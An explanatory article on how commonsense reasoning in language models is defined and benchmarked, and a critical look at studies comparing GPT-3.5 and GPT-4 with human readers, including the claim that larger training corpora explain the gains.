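# Commonsense reasoning in large language models and people, and whether larger pretraining corpora explain the gains

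## What is commonsense reasoning, and how is it tested in language models?

Commonsense reasoning is the use of everyday knowledge to work out what a text or situation leaves unsaid. For example, someone who finds a note on a kitchen table that reads "Out of milk, back in ten minutes" will conclude that the writer has gone to a nearby shop and will soon return with milk, though the note mentions neither a shop nor a purchase. People draw such conclusions all day, mostly without noticing. For computer programs, these conclusions were long among the hardest things to get right, because almost nobody had written down the necessary knowledge in a form a program could use.

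Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of ordinary text, and they now get many inferences of this kind right. This raises the questions of how they compare with people and why they improved. Some researchers attribute the improvement of OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) over GPT-3.5 (2022) to a larger body of training text. That may well be part of the reason, but OpenAI has never published how much text GPT-4 learned from.

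### What counts as common sense

*A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes common sense as implicit knowledge about everyday situations that people share. Some of it is physical (a car is heavier than an apple), some social (a person will feel happy after receiving gifts) and some temporal (cooking an egg takes less time than baking a cake). A commonsense inference applies such knowledge to a particular case. If Ann puts an egg on to boil just as her cake goes into the oven, a reader expects the egg to be ready first. This conclusion is plausible but not certain, since a very small cake might bake faster than the egg boils.

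The line between commonsense and other knowledge is blurry. Do, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, surveyed the research literature and found that most papers never say what features make a piece of knowledge commonsense. They distinguish it from encyclopedic and expert knowledge. The fact that electrons are smaller than mesons, for example, is encyclopedic, even though it appears in a test of common sense. In their data, the two features that best separated the categories were whether people can learn the knowledge from their own experience and whether it is only a mutual belief. They also quote Douglas Lenat, who built Cyc, a large database of everyday facts. Lenat considered a fact commonsense if saying it to someone would probably confuse or insult that person, as with "You have to be awake to eat." Such facts are a problem for a program that learns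 from text, because writers tend to leave out what every reader knows, a habit that researchers call reporting bias.

Nobody has since settled on a more precise definition. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) still describe commonsense reasoning as broad background knowledge about objects, events, other people's beliefs and goals, and likely consequences, rather than a single, well-defined skill.

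Research on commonsense reasoning is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1958) proposed that a program has common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough range of immediate consequences from what it is told and what it already knows. His example was a man at his desk at home who wants to be at the airport and whose car is also at home. The program McCarthy imagined needed sixteen premises to conclude that the man should walk to the car and drive. One was that if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z.

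Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed a test of commonsense reasoning in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words and contain a pronoun that refers to something different in each. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," "it" is the trophy, but if "big" is replaced with "small," "it" is the suitcase. The schemas are named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, whose own example had town councillors refusing demonstrators a permit because "they" either feared or advocated violence. The swap is meant to defeat programs that know only which words go together. Because the two words appear in much the same contexts but require opposite answers, such programs should do no better than chance. Levesque and colleagues concluded that a large corpus of English "would likely not help much."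 That prediction failed as far as scores were concerned, since language models had reached about 90% on variants of the test by 2019. The scores don't settle whether the models were reasoning, and *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) denies that any system of that time could do commonsense reasoning.

### How a language model learns from text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rare one may take three or four. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model goes through a huge body of text, called the pretraining corpus, and at each point assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After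 "She dropped the glass and it", texts often continue with "broke" or "shattered", and a model that predicts this well has learned something, in whatever form, about glasses and floors. Training on more text could improve a model's common sense in this way.

People measure a corpus in tokens and a model in parameters. Gopher, the DeepMind model that Hoffmann and colleagues tested, has 280 billion parameters, and its training text came from a collection of more than 2 trillion tokens. The amount of text a model trains on can differ from the size of the collection, because developers may sample only part of it or repeat some of it.

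Training compute is the total arithmetic that training takes. For a standard model a common approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of tokens the model processes in training, and *C* the number of additions and multiplications. The 6 comes from a rough count. To predict a token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes 2 + 4 operations for each parameter and each token. A model with 7 billion parameters that trains on 2 trillion tokens therefore needs about

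$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) = 8.4 \times 10^{22}$$

operations. A model twice as large that reads half as much text needs exactly the same number. So a compute figure, taken alone, does not reveal how much text a model read, and a model that used ten times the compute of its predecessor may owe the increase to more text, more parameters or some of each.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to answer requests. All later training is called post-training. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of requests with good responses. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes highly rated ones more likely. Post-training can change a model's test scores even if the pretraining corpus stays the same.

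### Five benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Research on common sense often uses the same five, all multiple-choice. They were difficult to make because each wrong answer has to be obviously wrong to a person without being identifiable from its wording alone.

HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the right ending for a short passage from four options. In one item, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog, and the dog is running around to avoid a bath. The right ending is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) took the passages from video captions and from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, so the right ending is what came next in the source. An early GPT language model generated the three wrong endings. For a passage about driving, one wrong ending is an instruction to stop at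 a red light for no more than two seconds.

The researchers chose these endings by adversarial filtering. The generating model wrote far more false endings than the test needed, and the researchers split the items at random into two parts. On one part they trained a second model, BERT-Large (a Google language model from 2018), to tell real endings from machine-written ones. In the other part they removed the false endings that BERT-Large easily identified and added ones that it misclassified. They then split the items again and repeated the process until BERT-Large's accuracy stopped falling. Finally, crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, read the remaining endings, and the researchers replaced any false ending that the workers found realistic.

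How well the filtering works depends on how well the generating model writes. An earlier test, *SWAG* (2018), used a weaker generator and filtered its endings with four small models that looked at stylistic features such as word choice and length. When Zellers and colleagues filtered that generator's endings again using BERT, BERT's accuracy settled at roughly 75%, where guessing gives 25%. With GPT's endings, it fell below 30%. Part of HellaSwag's early difficulty therefore came from choosing wrong answers that a particular 2018 model mistook for correct ones.

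WinoGrande is a large dataset based on the Winograd schemas, with a blank in place of the pronoun. In one example, Robert woke up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, so ___ had less time to get ready for school. The answer is Robert, but it becomes Samuel if "less" is changed to "more". The wrong option is just the other name, so no one has to write it separately. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, had crowd workers write the sentences in pairs, each pair around a word from a randomly assigned WikiHow article, which kept the writers from returning to the same few topics. Three other workers then checked each question. A question was kept if most of them answered it correctly, they found the options unambiguous, and word association alone did not give the answer away. Of 77,000 questions, 68% passed.

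A filter called AFLite then removed most of the remaining questions. It trains 64 simple classifiers on random portions of the data, using numerical summaries of the sentences from a language model, and discards questions that at least three quarters of the classifiers' predictions get right, up to 500 at a time. It removed, for example, a pair about William, who could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones because "he" was very weak, or very strong. A program can answer both by matching the unflattering word to the unflattering description and the flattering word to the flattering one, which requires no understanding of climbing. The filter left 12,282 questions, and it often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. About a third of the questions have no partner according to Sakaguchi and colleagues, and slightly more than half according to *The Defeat of the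 Winograd Schema Challenge*. By either estimate, a good part of WinoGrande lacks the safeguard of paired sentences that defined the original schemas. The answers to its official test questions are not public, so researchers usually report results on a separate set of 1,267, as *WinoWhat* (2025) notes.

Social IQa covers motives, feelings and what people do next. In one item, Alex has spilled a freshly made meal all over the floor, and the question is what Alex will want to do now. The options are to taste the food, mop up or run around in the mess. In *SocialIQA*, Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) started from ATOMIC, a database of some 24,000 short events with their likely causes and effects. Crowd workers turned these events into short stories with questions and right answers, and wrote some wrong answers by hand. Other wrong answers came from workers who saw the same story with a different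 question, such as what Alex needed to do beforehand, and answered it correctly ("have slippery hands"). These read like right answers because they were written as right answers to another question. For each of the 37,588 questions, the researchers picked two wrong options from four candidates.

*PIQA*, short for Physical Interaction: Question Answering, gives a practical goal and two proposed ways to reach it, only one of which works. For example, the goal might be to make an outdoor pillow, and the choices are to blow into a tin can and tie it with a rubber band, or to do the same with a trash bag. When Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019) first asked people to invent such tasks freely, many of the answers involved familiar objects such as forks and hammers. So they prompted each worker with a page from instructables.com, a website of do-it-yourself projects. The worker then wrote a goal,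 a solution and a "trick", a similar-looking solution that fails. In about 60% of the items, the two solutions differ by only one or two words. Other workers checked the items, and the researchers dropped those on which people disagreed, often because they needed specialist knowledge such as woodworking terms. They then filtered the remaining items with AFLite.

*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018), the oldest of the five, has five options per question and no adversarial filter. Its questions are based on ConceptNet, a database that links everyday concepts. A worker saw one concept, such as "river", and three others that ConceptNet relates to it in the same way, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". The worker then wrote three questions, each with a different one of the three as its only right answer. One question asks where a person can stand on a river to see water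 falling without getting wet. The answer is "bridge", so "waterfall" and "valley" serve as two of the wrong options. The worker added the other two, taking "stream" from ConceptNet and making up "bottom". The dataset contains 12,247 questions by 122 people, ten of whom wrote more than 85% of them.

Random guessing scores 50% on WinoGrande and PIQA, 33% on Social IQa, 25% on HellaSwag and 20% on CommonsenseQA, so raw scores on different tests are not directly comparable.

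### Two ways to score an answer

In one method, the prompt lists the question and all the options with letters, and the model replies with a letter. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) recommends this because the model processes the options together and has to produce only one token. However, the model must match each letter to its option, which small base models often do badly. A few solved examples in the prompt can help. Researchers call testing with such examples few-shot and testing without them zero-shot.

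In the other method the model never sees a list. The tester attaches each option in turn to the question, reads off how probable the model finds it, and counts the most probable option as the model's answer. A difficulty arises with length. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and every further token makes the product smaller, so short options have an advantage that has nothing to do with sense. The usual remedy is to take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and divide by the number of tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues score an answer *y* of *n* tokens to a question *x* like this:

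$$\text{score}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

This example uses an invented item and invented probabilities, and assumes that each word is one token. The prompt is "The ice cream stood in the sun for an hour. It", and the options are "froze" and "melted into a puddle".

| Option | Probability of each token | Sum of natural logs | Average per token |
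|---|---|---|---|
| froze | 0.02 | −3.91 | −3.91 |
| melted into a puddle | 0.30, 0.20, 0.50, 0.40 | −4.42 | −1.11 |

The answer with the higher score, meaning the one nearer zero, counts as the model's choice. The same model gets the item wrong when answers are scored by the plain sum, choosing the claim that ice cream freezes in the sun, and gets it right when they are scored by the average.

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes dividing an option's score by its length in bytes instead of tokens, which makes the result independent of how a model splits words into tokens. It also describes subtracting the score the option gets without the question, so that an option gets no credit for being a common phrase. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, divides by the number of characters for HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa. On one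 yes-or-no benchmark, dividing by characters slightly raises some models' scores because "yes" is one letter longer than "no".

Hoffmann and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt and the scoring formula could shift a model's performance by up to 19%, though neither has much to do with common sense. The scoring method also tends to depend on the type of model. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test in more than a hundred languages, scores base models by probability but has instruction-tuned models, including most commercial ones, write out their answers. A comparison between an open base model and GPT-4 can therefore reflect differences in testing method as well as differences between the models. Gevers and Daelemans avoid this by scoring all 23 of their models with average log-probabilities. They concede that the measure has flaws, and they can use it throughout because anyone can download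 the parameters of every model in their study.

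## How did GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compare with human readers?

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Complementary Advantages of ChatGPTs and Human Readers in Reasoning*, are among the researchers who attribute GPT-4's better common sense to a larger pretraining corpus. They gave the same reading questions to Chinese high-school students, ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) and ChatGPT Plus (running on GPT-4). GPT-4 beat the students by a wide margin on everyday situations and lost to them by nearly as wide a margin on local culture.

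### Chinese students and two versions of ChatGPT

The 114 students who volunteered were about 17 years old and had studied English for at least six years. Zhou and colleagues put the students' English at a low-intermediate level, with a vocabulary of nearly 4,150 words. The test was in English, and its commonsense part had 28 items.

Thirteen of the items were true-or-false statements about famous Chinese people and the customs of Fuzhou, a city in southeastern China. One was that Yuan Longping would give a speech at the students' school in June 2023, which is false because Yuan, a famous rice scientist, died in 2021. Another was that every family in Fuzhou gets out dice and bowls at the Mid-Autumn Festival to gamble for mooncakes, which is false because the game is a custom of Xiamen, a different city. The researchers expected the students to know such things because the students had lived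 in the area.

The remaining fifteen items were about daily life. They came from practice papers for the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam, and required choosing the best of four options to complete a text.

The researchers excluded papers with missing answers, which left 87. They then had each chatbot produce 87 complete sets of answers as well.

| | Local culture (13 items) | Daily life (15 items) |
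|---|---|---|
| Students | 86.83% | 67.66% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.98% | 75.17% |
| GPT-4 | 66.58% | 93.33% |

Students who did not know an answer usually said so ("never eaten/seen/heard it") and guessed. GPT-3.5 tended to make something up. In 69 of its 87 runs, for example, it stated that the writer Lu Xun had taught at Fuzhou University. In three runs it accepted the speech by the dead scientist on the grounds that Xinhua, the state news agency, had reported it, but the claim that Xinhua had reported it was part of the statement GPT-3.5 was supposed to judge.

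GPT-4 gave no wrong reasons on the first four items, which all depend on a famous person having died. It did much worse on food. One statement described Aojiu congee, a traditional porridge, as sweet and salty, when it is only sweet. GPT-3.5 agreed that it was both in 41 runs, and GPT-4 did so in 65. The next statement correctly described the congee as sweet, but GPT-4 still wrote that it was both sweet and salty in 62 runs, compared with 13 for GPT-3.5.

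Zhou and colleagues also tested inferences about emotions and causes, with 82 student papers and 82 runs of each chatbot. In the emotion test, readers had to name in one word what the main character of a short story felt. GPT-4 did best on positive emotions and the students did best on negative ones, though the results depended heavily on which words the researchers accepted. For a story meant to convey anger, 41 students wrote "angry", while both chatbots wrote "betrayed" in all 82 runs, which did not count as correct. The causal test consisted of five questions about a single horror story, in which a murderer hangs a man above the car where his female companion is waiting. Asked what was bumping against the car, 81.7% of the students correctly chose the man's legs. GPT-3.5 did so in 2.44% of runs and GPT-4 in none. But when asked why the police told the woman not to look back, GPT-4 answered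 correctly in every run, compared with 96.34% of the students and only 29.27% of GPT-3.5 runs. The researchers then told the chatbots, but not the students, to outline the plot and the key details and revise their answers. GPT-4 corrected its mistakes and GPT-3.5 did not.

### How far to trust these scores

GPT-4 scored 93.33% on daily life, which is exactly 14 out of 15, and Zhou and colleagues describe the result as a single incorrect response. GPT-4 most likely missed the same item every time, in which case the researchers would have learned as much from one run as from 87. The 87 students had different experiences and memories, while all 87 runs of a model used the same parameters. This difference shows in the emotion test, where the students came up with about 25 different words per story and each chatbot with about seven.

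Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, calls it pseudoreplication to analyze repeated runs of one model as if they were independent participants. One remedy he describes is to average the runs and count the model as a single unit. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) acknowledges that runs in fresh conversations may be independent samples of what one model tends to answer, so they do show how consistent it is. But they cannot stand in for a group of people, because counting them as participants makes the sample look bigger and the results more precise than they are.

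The 95% confidence interval around GPT-4's 93.33% depends heavily on what counts as an independent observation. If all 87 × 15 = 1,305 answers were independent, the interval would run from about 92% to 95%. If only the 15 items count, 14 of them correct, it runs from about 70% to 99%. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 on daily life is 2.7 items, and Zhou and colleagues report no significance test for it.

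The daily-life items also test knowledge of English. In the one item that the researchers print, a child called Salina Joe began to ___ when she was one year old, and the options are "sing", "cry", "say" and "talk". Common sense rules out "cry", since babies cry from birth, but choosing between "say" and "talk" depends on English usage, because "say" normally needs an object. The printed answer key gives "say", although "talk" is the natural answer. If the researchers scored with that key, a model that chose "talk" would lose the point in every run. Zhou and colleagues do not report which item GPT-4 missed, so it could be this one.

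Zhou and colleagues attributed the students' low score to limited vocabulary and a limited ability to analyze the context. GPT-4's lead of nearly 26 points therefore comes at least partly from knowing English better than the teenagers, who were reading a foreign language. According to Lin, the scores of people and models can be compared only if the test measures the same thing in both, which psychologists call measurement invariance. Zhou and colleagues checked only whether the two halves of each part of the test agreed with each other. They concluded from the coefficients, 0.71 and 0.70, that the materials were valid, but two halves of a pure vocabulary test would also agree.

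Another possibility is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Practice papers for a national exam often circulate with their answer keys, so these items may have been in both models' training data. The students were preparing for the same exam and may have seen some of them too. The researchers apparently wrote the local-culture statements themselves, so contamination would have raised the chatbots' scores on daily life but not on local culture. Excluding incomplete papers, which removed 27 of the 114, may have raised the students' scores, because students who leave an item blank often don't know the answer.

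The local-culture result is still meaningful, because the students beat GPT-4 by 20 points even though they were working in a foreign language there too.

### More training text as the explanation

Zhou and colleagues attribute GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 in common sense to its "much larger pre-training datasets". Their source for the advantage is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper by Bubeck and colleagues on early experiments with GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues give no figure for the size of either corpus, and *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI*, a 2023 survey, lists the datasets of both models as "N.A". Even with those figures, comparing the two finished models could show that one has more common sense, but not that more text is the reason. Showing that would require varying the amount of text while keeping everything else about the models the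 same.

The scores also fit the explanation less well than they first appear to. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, accuracy rose by 93.33 − 75.17 = 18.2 points on daily life but only by 66.58 − 61.98 = 4.6 points on local culture. Part of this difference comes from the format, since guessing scores 50% on true-or-false statements and 25% on items with four options. A common correction for guessing is

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{p - g}{1 - g}$$

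where *p* is the score and *g* is the score from pure guessing. This gives 0 to someone who guesses throughout and 1 to someone who gets everything right. On daily life the corrected scores are 67% for GPT-3.5 and 91% for GPT-4, a gain of 24 points. On local culture they are 24% and 33%, a gain of 9 points. So the daily-life gain is still more than two and a half times as large, where in raw points it was four times as large.

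The correction assumes that readers who don't know an answer guess at random, but the chatbots tended to accept statements as true. Most of the statements that Zhou and colleagues describe are false, so the local-culture score reflects this tendency as well as missing knowledge. In some runs, a chatbot gave the right fact but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, one response included the fact that the politician Liu Shaoqi had died in 1969 but still marked the statement about him as true.

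The first four local-culture statements are about nationally famous people. Of the other nine, most of those the paper describes are about Fuzhou's food and customs. If GPT-4's verdicts on the first four were as good as its reasons, then all of its errors, 4.34 per run on average, were on the other nine. It would have got about 52% of those nine right, which is close to chance.

The amount of text can explain these results only with a further assumption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-4's corpus was ten times the size of GPT-3.5's and had the same mix of topics. A fact about Fuzhou porridge that appeared 20 times in the smaller corpus would appear 200 times in the larger one, and a fact about boiling water would go from a million mentions to ten million. GPT-4 should then improve at least as much on the porridge fact as on the boiling-water fact, because GPT-3.5 had not yet learned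 the porridge fact. The opposite could happen if the additional text was mostly about other things, if 200 mentions are still too few for a model to learn a fact, or if GPT-4's training text described the porridge in Chinese and the model could not use that knowledge to answer in English. Any of these could be true, but they are claims about the content of the corpus or how models learn from it, and they do not follow from its size alone.

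Zhou and colleagues argue that ChatGPT got the local-culture items wrong because local culture lies outside its training data, but their evidence for this is the same wrong answers.

GPT-4 could also have scored higher on questions about daily life without having more everyday knowledge, perhaps because its English was better. If its corpus was larger and included more of the practice papers, the extra text would have raised its score through contamination, without giving it more common sense than GPT-3.5.

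### GPT-4 and adult native speakers

*Text understanding in GPT-4 versus humans* (Shultz, Wise and Nobandegani, 2025) avoided two of these problems. Its human scores came from North American adults hearing simple English, and GPT-4 had probably never seen its main test, the Discourse Comprehension Test, because the publishers keep it out of public view. Clinicians use this test with brain-damaged patients. It consists of mildly funny stories of about 200 words, each with eight yes-or-no questions. Half of the questions are about information stated in the story, and half are about information that is only implied.

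One of the stories, printed in full in Shultz and colleagues' preprint *Text Understanding in GPT-4 vs Humans* (2024), is about a garage sale. A man asks for a lumpy old mattress that is about to be thrown out, because his no-good father-in-law is coming to visit and he doesn't want him to get too comfortable. The story states that the women put up a sign at a shopping center. It implies that the man is married and that the day was not cold, since the women had made iced tea and sat down in the shade.

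The human scores came from an earlier study of 40 adults without brain damage, each of whom heard five stories and answered 40 questions. Shultz and colleagues ran 11 stories once through Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, which used GPT-4. GPT-4 answered 82 of the 88 questions correctly. It hedged on the other six, with replies such as "not specified", and gave no outright wrong answers.

| | People | GPT-4, hedges count half | GPT-4, hedges count zero |
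|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 93.1% | 96.6% | 93.2% |
| Stated information | 96.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Implied information | 90.5% | 93.2% | 86.4% |

The differences between people and GPT-4 are not statistically significant, either on all questions or on implied ones. The 86.4% figure is not in the paper, but it follows from the published counts because all six hedges were on questions about implied information. The figure matters because these are the questions that require commonsense inference. GPT-4 scores slightly higher than people on them if a hedge earns half a point and slightly lower if it earns nothing. Half a point is reasonable because a guess between yes and no would earn that on average, but people, unlike GPT-4, had to choose one.

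There is some evidence that GPT-4 hedges on things it has worked out. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), Strachan and colleagues compared language models with 1,907 people on tests of what others know, believe and mean. GPT-4 matched or outperformed people on several tests but did poorly at recognizing a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without realizing it. Lin recounts that GPT-4 would not give a definite answer when asked whether the speaker knew, but answered correctly when asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 was too cautious rather than unable to make the inference.

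But GPT-4 did not always infer what the story implied, even when its answer was right. When asked whether it was cold on the day of the garage sale, it correctly answered "no", but added that the story gives no information about the temperature. A person would probably have mentioned the iced tea in the story as evidence that it wasn't cold.

The people also had a harder task in one respect, because they heard each story and could not go back to it, while GPT-4 was given the whole text. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much rereading can matter. In that study, 120 people solved short puzzles about who had kissed, avoided or greeted whom. Those who could reread the sentences got 85.2% right, and those who could not got 73.0%. GPT-4 beat only the second group, while the newer GPT-5 beat both. The puzzles are closer to logic than to everyday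 stories, so the 12-point difference may not apply to stories. Rakshit and colleagues also consider the version without rereading a better test of natural comprehension, since people normally hear or read something only once. Still, GPT-4's tie with people who had listened to the stories does not show that it would tie with people who could read them.

Shultz and colleagues suspected that the stories were too easy to reveal any difference, so they also looked at the results OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 on three American admission tests, which include reading comprehension with harder texts. GPT-4 scored far above the average applicant, at the 93rd percentile on the reading and writing part of the SAT, the 99th on the verbal part of the GRE and the 97th on the LSAT, the law school test. The LSAT figure leaves out questions that OpenAI had found in the training data. The preprint gives OpenAI's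 main published result, the 88th percentile. The tests depend on vocabulary and careful argument at least as much as everyday knowledge, so they measure reading more than common sense. Because Shultz and colleagues did not test GPT-3.5, their study cannot show how much GPT-4 had improved or why.

### Reading times as a measure of inference

One study that included GPT-3.5 used no answer key. People read more slowly when a story stops making sense, and Hong, Ryzhova and colleagues (2024) used this in *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference* to find out what readers infer without asking them. They wrote 21 short stories about routine activities such as baking a cake or taking a bath. The usual course of such an activity, which most adults know, is called a script.

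Each story has three versions. In one version of a story about baking, Anne gets out the cake decorations before she starts. In another, she realizes she doesn't have any, and in the third, decorations never come up. About 70 words later, in all three versions, Anne adds star-shaped sprinkles to the finished cake. A reader who knows how people bake cakes should find this strange only in the version where she has no decorations.

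Hong and colleagues recruited 251 native English speakers online. Each read three different stories, one in each version, and the researchers timed how long they spent on the passage with the sprinkles. For the models, they measured surprisal, the negative log-probability of a word, which is high when a model assigns the word a low probability. Of the 20 models tested, text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, responded most strongly to the contradiction. The table converts the results from a logarithmic scale into percentages.

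| Versions compared | People's reading time | GPT-3.5's surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| No decorations, compared with decorations | 23% longer | 80% higher |
| Decorations not mentioned, compared with decorations | no significant difference | 68% higher |
| No decorations, compared with decorations not mentioned | 19% longer | no significant difference |

Both people and GPT-3.5 reacted to the contradiction, but they differed when the story did not mention decorations. People read on as if Anne had got them out, since someone who decorates a cake must have had something to decorate it with. The sprinkles were about as surprising to GPT-3.5 as when the story said Anne had no decorations. None of the other seven models that had reliably reacted to contradictions matched people either. For one of them, a smaller GPT-3 model, the sprinkles were significantly more surprising when the story had not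 mentioned decorations than when it had ruled them out.

One possible reason is that the models missed the word "didn't". To check this, Hong and colleagues asked a later version of GPT-3.5 whether cake decorations were available to Anne, and it answered correctly more than 90% of the time. They concluded that the larger models understand the negation but underuse script knowledge.

That conclusion may be too strong, because surprisal and reading time measure somewhat different things. Surprisal depends on how well a model predicted the exact words. A reader who knows only that Anne is baking has no reason to expect star-shaped sprinkles rather than chopped nuts, but will accept either without slowing down. An earlier mention of cake decorations makes sprinkles easier to predict, and Hong and colleagues suggest that this may happen even when the story mentions decorations only to say that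 Anne has none. A model that has learned how people decorate cakes could therefore still produce the numbers in the table.

Hong and colleagues could not include ChatGPT or GPT-4 because OpenAI's interface did not provide the probabilities they needed. Their results for older OpenAI models suggest that factors other than pretraining also matter. They note that text-davinci-003, unlike the others, went through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training. But text-davinci-001, which also had post-training, reacted to the contradiction less reliably than a GPT-3 model without post-training.

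## How large is the gap on standard tests, and has it closed?

GPT-4 clearly beat the Chinese students on the daily-life test, but that test had only fifteen questions. Standard benchmarks have thousands, and OpenAI ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two of them. In 2023, GPT-4 matched people on HellaSwag but was 6.5 points behind on WinoGrande. SimpleBench is a newer test of everyday reasoning with many trick questions. An early successor of GPT-4 scored only 25% on it, but by September 2026 the best models had passed the human average.

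### HellaSwag, WinoGrande and CommonsenseQA

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. For an earlier comparison, the table includes GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). GPT-4's CommonsenseQA score comes from *Mind meets machine* (2023), and the human scores come from the papers that introduced the three tests.

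| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-3.5 (2022) | GPT-4 (2023) | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.3% | 85.5% | 95.3% | 95.6% | 25% |
| WinoGrande | 77.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% | 94.0% | 50% |
| CommonsenseQA | – | – | 83% | 89% | 20% |

GPT-3 scored 16.3 points below people on both HellaSwag and WinoGrande. The gap shrank to 10.1 points on HellaSwag and 12.4 on WinoGrande with GPT-3.5, and to 0.3 and 6.5 with GPT-4. Chance alone could produce a 0.3-point difference on HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions, but the 6.5-point gap on WinoGrande is too large to be chance. If OpenAI used the usual set of 1,267 WinoGrande questions, GPT-4's score has a margin of error of about 1.8 points.

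Correcting for guessing widens the WinoGrande gap to 13 points, with GPT-4 scoring 75% and people scoring 88%. On HellaSwag, the corrected scores are 93.7% for GPT-4 and 94.1% for people.

GPT-4's lead over other companies' models was also smaller on WinoGrande than on HellaSwag. PaLM, a Google model from 2022, had already scored 85.1% on WinoGrande, above GPT-3.5 and 2.4 points below GPT-4. On HellaSwag, the best few-shot score that OpenAI could find for an outside model was 84.2%, about 11 points below GPT-4. One possible reason is that in HellaSwag a model has to identify how a real text continued, which is very close to what it practises in pretraining. In WinoGrande it has to identify who or what a sentence is about, and crowd workers wrote the sentences especially for the test.

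On CommonsenseQA, GPT-4 scored about 6 points below people. *ChatGPT is a Knowledgeable but Inexperienced Solver* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 models on a range of commonsense datasets and found that they had good accuracy overall but still did poorly in some domains.

Testing methods differed between the models. GPT-3's prompts included up to 20 solved examples for HellaSwag and 50 for WinoGrande, and the researchers scored its answers by probability. GPT-4's prompts included ten examples for HellaSwag and five for WinoGrande, and it chose from lettered options. Some of the improvement since GPT-3 may come from this change in method. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were given the same number of examples, so their scores are easier to compare.

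OpenAI ran these tests on the base version of GPT-4, before any post-training, so the model's 95.3% on HellaSwag comes from pretraining. That score could be due to a larger model as easily as a larger corpus, and OpenAI did not disclose the size of either.

### Common sense in practical tasks

*CRoW* (Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested common sense in six tasks that language software actually performs, rather than in a quiz, which is seldom where people use it. The model had to judge translations, conversational replies, conversation summaries, guesses at why someone wrote a headline, claims about whether an argument supports or opposes a belief, and the safety of an action.

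Most of the benchmark's material comes from existing datasets, and its wrong answers were made by changing a few words. In one example, the headline is about melting glaciers in China putting the water supply at risk, and the writer's intent is "Climate change is real and is showing its effects". A crowd worker first wrote down the everyday knowledge that connects the two, in this case that a water shortage is an effect. Then at most five words of the intent were changed so that it contradicted this knowledge but still sounded relevant, for instance by replacing "effects" with "causes". Three other workers checked each change. The benchmark has 16,541 candidate answers for 5,074 contexts.

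A model sees one candidate at a time and decides whether it is valid. Ismayilzada and colleagues report two scores. One is based on the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where *P* is the share of the candidates a model calls valid that really are valid, and *R* is the share of the valid candidates that it calls valid. They calculate the same thing for invalid candidates and average the two, which gives the macro-F1. A model that always gave the most common verdict would score only 36.4, even where that verdict was usually right.

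The stricter score is situational accuracy, the share of contexts for which the model judges every candidate correctly. A conversation in CRoW has about three candidate replies. If a model judged each reply correctly 80% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all three right in only 51% of conversations (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

| Macro-F1 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
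| Conversation replies | 67.6 | 72.4 | 87.0 |
| Conversation summaries | 68.7 | 89.6 | 98.9 |
| Intent behind headlines | 76.4 | 84.0 | 93.9 |
| Support or opposition | 67.7 | 79.6 | 88.1 |
| Safety of actions | 85.6 | 89.7 | 97.8 |
| Chinese to English | 66.6 | 75.9 | 87.9 |
| English to French | 50.1 | 54.5 | 83.0 |
| English to German | 50.6 | 54.4 | 89.9 |
| English to Russian | 48.9 | 54.1 | 89.9 |
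| **Average** | **64.7** | **72.7** | **90.7** |
| **Average situational accuracy** | **30.5** | **45.0** | **84.0** |

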